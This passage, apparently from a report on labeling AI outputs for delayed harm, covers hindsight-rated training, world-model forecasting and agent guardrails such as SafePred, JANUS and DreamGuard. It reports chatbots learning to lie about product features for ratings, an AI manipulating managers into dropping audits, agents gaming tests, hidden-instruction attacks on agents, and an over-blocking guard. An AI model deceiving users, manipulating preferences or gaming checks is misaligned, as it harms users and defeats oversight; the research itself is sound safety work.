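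The researchers also scored what the user actually got, which they call true utility. Choosing nothing scores 0, and an option that fails the requirement scores −1. An option that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.625. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

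| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

As training with immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. True utility averaged −0.71, and no purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Training with hindsight ratings reversed the trend, although a true utility of 0.18 isn't much better than the 0 a customer would get by buying nothing.

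Real people responded in much the same way. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-ratings version's score fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the immediate-ratings version and 0.43 for the hindsight version, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. But the participants were spending pretend money to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the training ratings came from a language model.

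### Why an imperfect simulation can help

The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger one, but training with it still raised true utility from −0.71 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. In the television example, suppose the simulator estimates a 40% chance of 8K when the true chance is 10%. The hindsight value of the misleading answer is then −0.2, which is still below 0, so the honest answer scores higher. At 60%, the misleading answer would score higher, but the chatbot couldn't raise the estimate from 40% to 60% by praising the television more warmly.

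The argument depends on the simulator being independent of the output being judged. When the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This is easy with shopping advice, which affects the outcome only through what the customer buys. The prompt needs to include which television the customer chose, but not how the chatbot described it.

Code and actions fit the condition less well. To predict what happens to the billing service, the simulator must be told that the agent upgraded Python, so the judge can withhold only the agent's explanation of why the upgrade is safe. When the output is a program, the simulator needs the program itself as input. An AI system trained against such a simulator might learn to write programs whose danger the simulator fails to predict.

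Independence also doesn't stop training from exploiting mistakes that the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every expensive television has 8K resolution, the chatbot will earn good ratings by steering customers to expensive ones, without having to deceive the simulator. More varied checks against real products would expose this kind of error, but real outcomes are hard to get for harms that take years to appear.

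Liang and colleagues also prove that looking N steps ahead gives almost the same comparison between two AI systems as looking ahead forever, if N is large enough. The error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst result of any one step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before it. The error shrinks because later steps count for less. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a disaster two years away counts about one 1,500th as much as the same disaster today. A judge with a five-year horizon who considers lost patient records equally bad in any year gets no reassurance from this proof. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated causes over a long period. Their experiments stopped at whether a purchase met one requirement.

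### When the people affected approve

Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what a chatbot told the buyer. But some outputs change what people want, and the people affected may then be poor judges of the outcome.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In their example, an AI system decides whether to show people an advertisement that makes them obsessed with paperclips. People who see it devote themselves to paperclips and are delighted. If the developer later asks them whether the AI was right to show it, they say yes, but they would have been appalled if they had seen a prediction of their future lives beforehand. An AI system trained on the later answers would learn to produce more such advertisements.

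Manipulation of this kind can look less strange. An assistant that advises a company's managers might gradually persuade them that audits are a waste of money. A year later, the managers rate the advice highly, but they have stopped the audits that could have revealed any losses.

The formulas for foresight and hindsight value assume that the user's preferences stay fixed, but a real evaluator's preferences can change. In the *RLHS* method, the evaluator who sees the simulated outcome has also been through the conversation. If the conversation changed what they want, showing them the outcome won't change it back.

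The proposed remedy separates prediction from judgment. Developers train a model on the actual outcomes of earlier actions so that it can predict the outcome of a new one. Before anyone takes the new action, people decide whether they want the predicted outcome. Some researchers are building predictive guardrails for agents that work this way. The result is still a hindsight label, but the people who assign it have not lived through the consequences, and nothing the AI does later can change their judgment.

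This works only if the judge can understand the predicted future. If it is full of unfamiliar technology and customs, the judge may fall back on whether the people in it seem happy, and manipulated people can seem very happy. The same thing happens if the prediction consists of reports that those people will write. A prediction that the managers will call the accounts healthy in next year's report is much less useful than a prediction of what the bank balances will be. (One suggestion for very unfamiliar futures is to hand the judgment to one's own near-future self, a little at a time.)

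Judging in advance has a drawback too, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Someone who dreads moving to another city may be glad of it a year later, having learned things about life there that they couldn't have known before. A judge who always went with the earlier opinion would label such good advice "harmful".

A workable compromise is to rely on later observers for facts and the earlier judge for values. Before the assistant advises the managers, the judge writes down which events would count as harm, such as a theft that nobody detects for six months. A year later, an outside auditor who has never spoken to the assistant checks whether any of these events occurred. The managers' opinion of the advice can go in the record, but the label doesn't depend on it.

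### Harms that nobody can wait for

Hindsight labels are practical when a harm is common and a company can tolerate a few occurrences, as with a failed billing service or several of the links in the hospital chain. If 20 of 200 hospitals have the setting blank on some machines, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%, which is enough to rule out the 20% that would have changed the label. Later links are harder to measure because the judge needs to know how often backups fail at hospitals that leave settings blank and have just lost a shared drive. There may be only a few such hospitals, or none.

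Judges could not practically estimate the chance of the whole chain by observing outcomes. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a judge would have to follow about 300,000 similar programs for five years, and see no disasters, to be 95% confident that the true chance was below the threshold. By then, nobody would be using the model that wrote them. If the true chance was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, those programs would cause about 19 disasters on average, at $1 billion each. Nobody could label an output as having caused the catastrophes that Xu had in mind, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, because nobody would survive them.

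## Forecasting an output's consequences with a world model

A judge can try to simulate an output's consequences before anyone uses it. This requires a world model and a list of harms to compare the model's predictions with.

### From a description of the present to a label

Suppose an agent proposes to delete old logs from a bank's payment server. The judge starts by describing the situation. The disk is nearly full, the logs are the only record of who changed which payment, and an audit is due in the spring. A world model rarely has the whole picture, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, explain that it must then infer the rest from earlier observations and actions. If nothing in the description or the history mentions the audit, the model can only guess that there might be one. (For a piece of hazardous knowledge, the description would have to include what the recipient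 already knows.)

Next, the judge inserts the output by telling the model that the agent has deleted the logs. For the baseline, the judge prepares a second copy of the description in which the agent moves the logs to cheap storage instead.

In a rollout, the model then predicts what follows, one event at a time, until it reaches the horizon. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for agents that use computers. The world model alternates between predicting what the screen will show and choosing the agent's next action. For the payment server, it would also have to choose what employees, thieves and auditors do over two years. These choices may differ between rollouts, so the judge runs many.

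The judge checks every predicted state against the list of harms, which might include "an auditor cannot reconstruct the payments". Checking only the final state could miss a harm that somebody later covers up.

The last step is to turn the results into a label. Suppose losing the records would cost 100 times as much as storing them, so the threshold for calling the deletion harmful is a 1 percentage point increase in the probability of loss. The harm occurs in 40 of 1,000 rollouts with the deletion and in 10 of 1,000 with the baseline. The deletion adds about 3 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 4.4, so the judge labels it harmful. If the range had included 1, the judge would have had to run more rollouts or label the deletion "undetermined".

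Mei and colleagues don't need this last step, because they only rank the rollouts of several possible actions. A ranking is enough for an agent that has to pick one action, but the top-ranked action can still be harmful. A judge who uses rankings should at least include the baseline among the candidates.

### Rollouts and direct questions

The judge could skip the rollouts and ask the model how likely it is that an auditor will need these logs within two years. The main reason to do so is that mistakes in a rollout accumulate, because each predicted event feeds into the next prediction. If every step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step rollout is entirely right only about 37% of the time.

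Mistakes can also grow. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give an upper limit for the error after K steps:

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

If a world model's error in one step is at most ε, and one step can multiply the difference between two states by at most L, then its error after ten steps is at most 10ε when L is 1, but the bound rises to about 113ε when L is 1.5. Predicting the outcome K steps ahead directly avoids this accumulation of error, but that prediction is harder to learn, and it gets harder as K grows.

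Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. When a trained controller moved a running robot, the rollout model's error after 100 steps was about 25 times the direct model's. When the movements were random, the rollout model's error was less than twice the direct model's after 100 steps, and after 200 steps the rollout model was more accurate.

Language models have a similar weakness over long sequences. Mei and colleagues found that three models picked the correct next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time, but only 50% to 65% of their plans for a whole task matched the software's real procedure. When the prompt included relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of the plans matched. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the effect of the tutorials suggests that some long-range errors come from missing facts, which a judge can supply.

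Rollouts show the links in the chain of events, whereas a direct answer such as "2%" gives the judge nothing to check. For example, if an employee steals money in a rollout and an auditor can't trace it, the judge can look up how often such events happen.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to keep the links between steps without accumulating errors. The model receives the starting state and the full list of future actions, then predicts in one pass what each action will change. Ordinary code applies those changes and leaves everything else as it was, so no predicted state goes back into the model. Ten steps ahead, the method scored 9% and 12% better than the strongest alternative in two text environments, and it cut the error in a third environment by nearly 30%. When the researchers planted a false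 fact in the state, step-by-step rollouts carried it forward, while its effect faded with the new method.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether each model's predictions changed appropriately when the actions changed, and only their own model's clearly did. This matters for labeling because a world model that predicts the same future with and without the output will assign every output zero harm, however realistic that future looks.

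However, the method needs a list of future actions, and nobody has one for the bank's employees. It is also unclear whether a judge should generally prefer rollouts or direct questions, since *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that neither was always best. Frequent new forecasts help in either case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists periodically returning to observed evidence among several useful remedies, none of which eliminates the problem. A guardrail does this automatically if it makes a new forecast before each of an agent's actions.

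### SafePred's forecast and policy check

Chen and colleagues built SafePred, a guardrail for computer-using agents that predicts long-term risk directly. They avoid rollouts because an attacker or a change in the environment can create a new risk at any step, and a rollout of limited length can't cover all of these risks.

Before the agent acts, SafePred gives a language model the task, a text version of the screen, the proposed action, up to seven recent steps, the agent's current plan and a list of safety policies. A language model has already extracted these policies from written documents and merged the duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.

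The world model makes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of whether the action will help or hinder the rest of the task, whether it is reversible, and what it might block later. The model then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the model explains the problem and suggests alternatives. The agent then revises its plan and proposes a new action, which goes through the same check. The agent gets a limited number of attempts.

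In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" when a script asked for an administrator's password. The world model predicted that this could leave a password exposed in logs or shared code. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the real password.

The risk score reflects how serious the violations are, not how likely the harm is, and there is no baseline. A remote harm and a near-certain one could get the same score if they violate the same policy. The long-term prediction formally ends with the task, so a later event, such as an audit next spring, affects the score only if the model's output happens to include it and a policy covers it.

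Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may be attacked or misbehave on its own. In WASP, attackers hide instructions in web pages. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies, then the percentage it completed.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, all 100 tasks | OS-Harm, 44 long-term tasks | WASP |
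|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 22 | 93 / 23 | 55 / 63 |
| General safety warning | 95 / 16 | 100 / 2 | 77 / 55 |
| Agent reads the policies | 92 / 17 | 93 / 18 | 89 / 62 |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks without forecasting | 93 / 24 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 76 |
| SafePred | 99 / 35 | 100 / 25 | 98 / 98 |

The table lists SafePred's completion rate on long-term tasks as 25%, whereas Chen and colleagues report 35%. Their figure is the same as its rate for all tasks, and 35% of the 44 long-term tasks isn't a whole number. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total successes leaves 11 of 44, or 25%.

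The gains on WASP are large, but Chen and colleagues classify all of its attacks as short-term risks. On the long-term tasks, compliance rose from 41 to 44 and completed tasks from 10 to 11. A general safety warning in the agent's prompt also brought compliance to 44, although the agent then completed only one task. These results are weak evidence that forecasting prevents delayed harm.

A task counted as long-term if the agent's action could make later problems harder to detect, serve a measure of success instead of the real goal, create a security risk that isn't immediately visible, or make human review harder. Examples include storing passwords as plain text and writing code that returns the answers a test expects. The 44 tasks are 22 tasks in two versions each. A language model judged whether the agent had complied, and nobody simulated or waited for the later harm. The test therefore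 measured whether agents avoided actions that people consider risky and did not check whether the forecasts were right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks barely represent delayed harm.

### Training a model to forecast what matters

SafePred relies mainly on a general language model's existing knowledge. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model specifically to forecast for a safety verdict. The model first summarizes how the agent's run is likely to continue, then uses the summary to label the run safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. During training, half of a summary's reward is for matching what happened and half is for leading to a correct verdict. This teaches the model to include events such as a coming file deletion and leave out irrelevant details. The training data came from simulated runs labeled by GPT-5.5.

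Across four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe behavior succeeded 7.1% of the time with this guard and 39.7% without one. The researchers tested variations of the method on three of these benchmarks, where the unmodified version had a rate of 7.2%. Forecasting helped, since the rate rose to 12.3% when the model skipped the summary. Giving the model a summary of the true future lowered the rate to 5.2%, so even perfect forecasts would have removed only two of the remaining seven percentage points.

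Xiong and colleagues also lowered the rate to 3.4% by giving the verdict more weight during training. But the agent then completed only 46% of the harmless tasks in their test, down from 68%, probably because the new guard blocked more actions of every kind, whether harmful or not.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that summarizes the run as a fixed-length list of numbers. Instead of writing a forecast, it predicts how these numbers will change if the agent takes the proposed action, and calculates one score for immediate harm and another for gradual drift toward harm. In training, the step that does the harm has a target drift score of 1, and earlier steps have lower targets the further they are from it. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score is high. If the combined evidence is worrying but less clear, it holds the action, which is much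 like labeling it "undetermined".

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took seven seconds or more in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, which is worse than random guessing.

DreamGuard had an advantage here, because Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from SafetyDrift. On three other benchmarks, it flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of the safe runs. Its successful early warnings on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action, far short of a two-year horizon. DreamGuard outputs only scores, so a person who doubts a warning has no predicted events to examine.

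### Exploring possible events level by level

These guardrails forecast what happens to a computer system during a task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, try to forecast how advice affects society over years. They give a language model a user's question and a chatbot's answer, and ask what events could follow if somebody acted on the answer. They then ask what could follow from each of those events, and so on, covering all the events at one level before going on to the next (a breadth-first search). An event can have several causes, so the result is a graph.

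The model rates each event's likelihood, given the events before it, as low, medium or high, and its severity on the same scale. It also estimates whether the event would occur within days, months or years. The search stops at a maximum depth or when every event at the newest level has a low likelihood.

The method then selects the events ranked highest for likelihood and severity. The model lists the groups of people these events would affect, such as small business owners, and describes each group's likely concerns. The chatbot uses this feedback to rewrite its answer. Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot on the rewritten answers so that it wouldn't need a new simulation each time.

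The stopping rule could make the search miss rare disasters. In the hospital example, every link has a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, which a model might well rate as low. If the other events at that level were also unlikely, the search would stop before it reached the deleted records. The computation needed grows quickly with depth. If each event leads to five more, the sixth level alone has 15,625 events. The ratings also can't be used to calculate a chain's probability, because "low" can't be multiplied by "medium". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the uncertainty in these chains.

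To test the method, Sun and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 prompts about indirect harm in areas such as education, work and relationships. The prompts look harmless, but acting on the answers could have bad results that aren't obvious. For each prompt, a language model also proposed long-term consequences, and human annotators decided whether these made sense before choosing the final label. Sun and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy at recognizing indirect harm by more than 20%. However, consequences proposed by a language model helped determine the correct labels, so the test may favor a method that generates consequences in the same way.

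They also compared rewritten answers with those from other methods on three existing safety benchmarks, using GPT-4o to pick the safer answer in each pair. When the chatbot was a version of Vicuna, an older open model, the new method's answers beat those from a debate between several AI agents 92%, 76% and 54% of the time. These benchmarks consist largely of openly harmful requests, so the chatbot has little need to predict effects years ahead.

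Sun and colleagues compared the simulated events with real ones in only one case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Without giving the year or any names, they described an engineering team that wanted software to detect emissions tests and adjust the engine. The chatbot first offered to help. The simulation then predicted an investigation and a public outcry, both of which had happened, and the rewritten answer advised against the plan. But the language model's training data almost certainly covered the scandal, and the model could still use that information without the names. A fairer test would use events that took place after the model's training ended.

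### How many rollouts a label needs

For a rare disaster, the judge needs a probability, which rollouts can provide. As with clean fuzzing runs, if n independent rollouts produce no disaster, the 95% upper limit on the simulated chance of disaster is about 3/n.

After 300 rollouts without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk is about 1%. That would be useful for the log deletion, whose threshold was 1%, but it is 1,000 times too high for the folder-emptying program, whose threshold was one in 100,000. If the program's true risk were 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which would make it harmful, 300 rollouts would still have a 98% chance of containing no disaster.

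Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts. At ten cents each, they would cost $30,000, or three times the cost of withholding the program.

The judge can use far fewer rollouts by estimating each link in the chain separately. The first 300 rollouts start from today and show how often another team copies the program. The next 300 start from simulated futures in which a team has copied it, and show how often nobody adds the check. All six links take 1,800 rollouts. If each link has a probability of 0.2, about 60 of the 300 rollouts at each stage will continue to the next. The product of the six estimates then has a standard error of about 28%, which is small enough to distinguish 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻⁵. But this method only estimates the probability of a chain the judge already had in mind, so it can miss unforeseen disasters that ordinary rollouts could reveal.

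The judge's rollouts estimate only the probability of disaster in the simulator. If hospital backups always work in the world model, 300 million rollouts will contain no lost records, and the calculated upper limit on the risk will be one in 100 million. More rollouts reduce sampling error but don't correct the model's mistakes. Even a small doubt about the model can matter more than sampling error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits some route to disaster, and that this route, if it exists, has a 1% chance of happening. That alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is ten times the threshold.

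### Searching for the worst plausible branch

The judge can search for the most harmful plausible future instead of sampling futures at random. For example, the judge might ask the model how the folder-emptying program could destroy a hospital's records, then follow the most dangerous branch at each step. This could find the blank setting and the failed backups in a few attempts, while random rollouts might need tens of thousands. The search is a good way to discover chains, and it doesn't require the model to estimate their probabilities exactly.

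The drawback is false alarms, because almost any useful output could plausibly lead to disaster. For each of 10,000 log deletions, a good language model could describe an auditor who later needs the logs. A judge who labels by the worst branch would flag all 10,000, although only three do harm. Requiring a more plausible story doesn't help much if the stories for the harmless deletions sound just as plausible as the three true ones.

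Errors in the check make this worse. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless branches as disasters. If the judge examines 100 harmless branches and keeps the worst result, the chance of a false alarm is about 63%, and with 300 branches it is about 95%. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm about the same output.

Lin and colleagues deal with a similar problem in DreamGuard, which checks every step of a run and can raise a false alarm at any of them. They take the highest score from each of many safe runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maximums exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. A judge could do the same with the score of each output's worst branch. But the threshold would rise with the number of branches, so the judge would miss more of the weaker warnings. The judge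 would also need outputs known to be safe over the whole horizon, which for a five-year horizon means outputs at least five years old.

A better use of the worst branch is to decide which facts to look up. For the log deletions, that branch involves a future audit, so the judge can ask the bank which of its servers have an audit coming. The bank probably knows, and with that information the judge can label most of the 10,000 deletions without running another simulation.

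## Testing the world model's forecasts

A judge who plans to rely on a world model should first find out how much harm its forecasts miss. Suppose the judge tests the model on 10,000 agent actions that people have already labeled, 100 as risky and the rest as harmless. The model flags 40 of the risky actions and 240 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 40 | 60 | 100 |
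| Harmless | 240 | 9,660 | 9,900 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 9,700 actions, so its accuracy is 97%. But its recall is 40%, and its precision is 40 out of 280, or about 14%. A program that called every action harmless would have an accuracy of 99% and a recall of zero. When harm is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless cases, so it is better to look at recall first.

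Precision depends on both the model and how common harm is in the test. This model flags 40% of risky actions and about 2.4% of harmless ones. If half of the test actions had been risky, its precision would have been about 94%. If three of 10,000 log deletions were harmful, it would catch one or two of them and raise about 242 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.5%. A judge should therefore recalculate precision for the rate of harm they expect in real use.

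The test also needs enough risky cases. If a model catches 40 of 100 risky cases, its true recall is probably between 30% and 50%, but if it catches 4 of 10, the range widens to between 12% and 74%. Either estimate applies only to the kinds of harm in the test, so a model that predicts leaked passwords may still miss a failed audit two years later.

### Recall at later steps

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured how well seven models predict an agent's immediate and later safety violations. They used recorded runs from two simulated environments: HarnessAudit, which has digital office tasks with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench, which has household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Each model received the history of a run and the agent's proposed action, then predicted whether the action at a given step would break a safety rule.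 The proposed action counted as the first step, and the predictions went up to the sixth step in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench.

For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The models also got worse at naming the rule the agent would break. Some partly recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively stable recall when it predicted a later step directly. With Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, simulating the run step by step gave higher accuracy at the sixth step than predicting it directly, but lower recall. Choosing the method with higher accuracy would therefore have meant missing more risky actions.

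Zhao and colleagues treated the recorded continuation of each run as the truth. This takes little compute, but a recording shows only one possible future. If a deletion leads to harm in 30% of possible futures, this method will usually count a correct warning of the danger as a false alarm. Replaying the run many times from the same point would provide a fairer target.

The scoring is also strict about timing. If a model predicts a violation at step three and it happens at step four, the scoring counts one false alarm and one miss. A judge who only wants to know whether harm will occur within two years would count that forecast as correct, so these recall figures may understate how useful the forecasts are for labeling.

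A more serious limitation is that the test has no baseline. In one of the study's examples, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, then publishes a version containing personal identifiers. A model earns credit for predicting the violation when the agent opens the report, although opening it did no harm and the agent could still have removed the identifiers. The harm formula requires the difference that one output makes, but the model has only predicted what the agent will do. Each recording also ends with its run, so the test can't account for anything that happens to the report afterward.

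### Good next-step predictions from a bad map

When harm is too distant to observe, checking that the model predicts the next step well isn't enough, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

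The researchers then reconstructed the street map that these directions implied. It looked little like Manhattan, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. The models had still given good routes, but their performance broke down when the researchers added detours.

In a simplified version of Connect Four, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Almost every position allows the same next moves, so checking only the next move can't show whether the program keeps track of the board.

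Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different positions, the model finds the continuations that are possible from only one of the positions.

A judge can run two tests on the world model's forecasts, using the example of an agent that deletes logs from a payment server. First, the forecasts should match whether the agent uses a typed command or a file manager, because the server ends up the same. Second, the forecasts for next spring's audit should differ between deleting logs that have a backup and deleting the only copy, even though the next screen shows more free disk space in both cases. If they don't differ, then even a model that predicted the next screen perfectly has failed to account for whether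 a backup exists, which is the one fact that matters for the label.

In another example, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits and then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the forces it produced followed a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

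These small models, each trained on one kind of data, show that a model can predict next steps almost perfectly and still be wrong about how its world works. They don't show that a current language model misunderstands banks or hospitals. The finding matters for labeling because the judge often wants to know what happens after an output changes a situation in a way the training data may hardly cover.

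### How well people and AI forecast real events

The tests above cover a few steps in a small simulated world. For forecasts that look years ahead, a judge would want a record of old forecasts that somebody has since checked, but such records are scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that past long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that the information needed to check them may be private, untrustworthy or no longer available.

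*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few usable records of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. By 2022 they could score all the forecasts.

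The next table combines the three horizons, counting forecasts above 50% as warnings and leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%. The recall and precision figures are calculated from the counts of right and wrong forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues report.

| Forecasters | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 96% | 74% | 77% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 94% | 41% | 55% |
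| Borders, specialists | 90% | 37% | 76% |
| Borders, others | 89% | 34% | 73% |

The nuclear specialists were barely more accurate than everyone else, but they correctly predicted nearly twice as large a share of the events that occurred. Specialist knowledge hardly helped with forecasts about borders. Both kinds of forecast got worse further into the future, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

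The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because no others on the list became declared nuclear powers. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results therefore show that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible in some areas, but not that anyone can forecast a chain of six events. A judge also can't assume that an expert on hospital software will forecast more like the nuclear specialists than the border specialists.

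AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but the evidence covers much shorter periods than the long chains of events that labels must account for. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The questions concerned events between May and August 2026.

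ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and others are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with today's systems. A system appears on a preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it submits its forecasts, and on the main one after 50 days.

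Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding, though the company has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. One of its objections is that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market is overreacting. This matters for labeling because no market offers a price on whether a particular hospital's backups will fail, so a judge's world model would have to forecast that without market prices.

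Results over 50 days can show that a model is good at estimating links that settle quickly, such as whether a team will release its installer next month, but not whether it can follow the remaining links over five years, a period more than 36 times as long. The later links also depend on how AI develops, since better AI may help a defender or an attacker find a flaw sooner, and forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it then did.

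Each link in the chain after the first is also conditional on the earlier ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

The harm formula requires separating cause from coincidence, which even a good conditional forecast may not do. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can save, change in one respect and replay many times, to test whether AI can make this distinction. The replays show how much difference the change makes, so researchers can check a causal forecast directly. A judge could run the same test on a copied server.

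### Calibration and rare disasters

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events with a forecast of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Calibration matters a lot in the hospital example, where the label depended on whether each link had a probability of 0.1 or 0.2.

An error of that size is easy to detect in a single type of link. Suppose a model gives each of 200 teams a 10% chance of copying a program without reading it. If 40 of them do, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, so the judge knows that 10% is too low.

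But calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that gave every one of the 10,000 actions in the first table a 1% chance of being risky would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which actions to stop. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists and generalists were almost equally well calibrated on nuclear weapons. The specialists' advantage came almost entirely from distinguishing the countries that would get the weapons from those that wouldn't.

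Good calibration on common events is also weak evidence of good calibration on rare ones, partly because there is too little data to check forecasts of rare events. Checking a risk of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 programs. Another reason is that rare disasters can have different causes from common failures. A backup often fails because of one faulty disk, while losing all of a hospital's records may require several safeguards to fail together, perhaps because the same overworked person looks after them all. A model can be trained on thousands of disk failures without a single example of safeguards failing together.

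The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, hides mistakes about rare events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of the hospital disaster at 10⁻⁶ and another at 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Both score almost 0 if the disaster doesn't happen and almost 1 if it does, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them.

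A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates the two forecasters better. If the disaster occurs, the first scores 13.8 and the second 9.7, which clearly penalizes the first for dismissing the risk. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring when the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes. The scores still differ little unless a disaster occurs.

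Their own data show how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists had the better Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of a war is weak evidence that 5% was the better estimate.

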